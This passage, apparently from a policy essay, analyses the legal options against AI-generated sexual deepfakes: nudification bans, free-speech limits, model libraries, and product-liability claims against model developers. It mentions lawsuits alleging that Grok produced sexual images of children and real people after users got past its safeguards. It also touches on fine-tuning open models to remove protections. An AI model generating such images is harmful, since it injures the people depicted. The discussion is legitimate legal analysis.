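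The office adds that xAI's own speech isn't at stake, because users write the prompts, and that xAI can't argue on those users' behalf because it forbids them to nudify real people. If Grok's rules already ban most of what the law bans, xAI loses little by obeying, though it could still object to paying a penalty each time a user gets past its safeguards.

The state's argument about tools fits a dedicated nudification site better than a general image editor. The site has only one function, so banning that function is much like banning a product. With a general editor, the law permits the software but forbids one kind of picture, which looks more like a rule about content. A court could accept the argument for the site and reject it for the editor.

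Adding an exception for consent to the law would address Tewson's example, but providers would then have to verify consent. A tick-box would be easy to abuse, as the tests of voice-cloning products showed. A strict check would cost money and reveal who wants sexual images of themselves. A safe harbour for providers that make a reasonable effort would reduce the burden but leave some victims without a claim. The version of the law most likely to survive in court may therefore protect fewer people than the one that passed.

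There is also good reason to act before anyone shares an image. A law that covers only sharing does not apply to a man who makes sexual images of 80 acquaintances and keeps them, and once he posts one, it may be impossible to remove every copy. A law against making such images without consent would cover him and leave lawful uses of the tool alone. It would be hard to enforce, though, because nobody may learn of an image until it spreads. That difficulty is the main argument for acting against the tool.

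Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, doubts that narrower drafting would solve the constitutional problem. Mei argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, because none of the established exceptions, such as obscenity, fits it well. *Casillas* suggests that courts can uphold a carefully limited law even without such an exception. Child sexual abuse material is also different, since the US Supreme Court has long allowed states to ban child pornography.

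Mei argues that a law forcing platforms to moderate is probably unconstitutional too, because courts increasingly treat a platform's choice of what to host as its own protected speech. If courts extended this to model libraries, American lawmakers could find it hard to require Hugging Face or Civitai to remove particular models. Mei does not welcome this result and calls for courts to rebuild the doctrine. Until they do, people who want to keep models open but police the libraries that host them may have to rely on voluntary rules and on payment companies, whose conditions the First Amendment does not restrict. Civitai's ban on models of real people shows that pressure from payment companies can be effective, but the ban also removed innocent models.

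### Treating developers as manufacturers

Lawsuits for damages could change what developers do without a law restricting which models they may release. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose holding developers liable under ordinary product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay when a badly designed product injures someone. They rule out users, who are hard to identify and usually can't afford to pay, and platforms, because Section 230, a federal law of 1996, protects them from liability for what their users post. The developers of generative models know about the harm, profit from the technology and can change its design, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that Section 230 does not protect them.

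Under their proposal, a generator would have a design defect if it lacked the safeguards needed to prevent "easy, anonymous, and untraceable creation" of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. A victim could claim compensation for the harm or the profits the company made from it. The company would choose how to fix the defect, for example by blocking such images or by making each one traceable to an account.

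This works well for hosted products. A victim of Grok could point out that Gemini and ChatGPT refused the same kind of request, which suggests that a safer design was available. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists a class action by five children and two cases brought by Arkansas families, all over sexual images allegedly made with Grok. It also notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. Sums that large may influence a company more than a policy document does.

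The proposal is harder to apply to open models. Their developers cannot trace a picture to an account, and those who give their weights away may have no profits to hand over. Several people may also have changed the model before someone used it to harm the victim. If a developer filtered its training data, a stranger fine-tuned the model on sexual images, and a third person built an app on the result, a court would have to decide how much of the harm came from the original design. Bommasani and colleagues' concern applies here, because a developer liable for everything done with its model would probably stop publishing weights. Liability would then have the same effect as a gating law, even though no legislature had voted for one.

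Courts could avoid this by judging a developer only on what it could reasonably have done before release. A company would have a defence if it had filtered its data, tested the model under fine-tuning and published the results. That standard would give developers a legal reason to take the steps Kamachee and colleagues recommend, while leaving careful developers free to release models. It would do little about models already public, or about developers in countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The victim would also have to prove which model made the picture.
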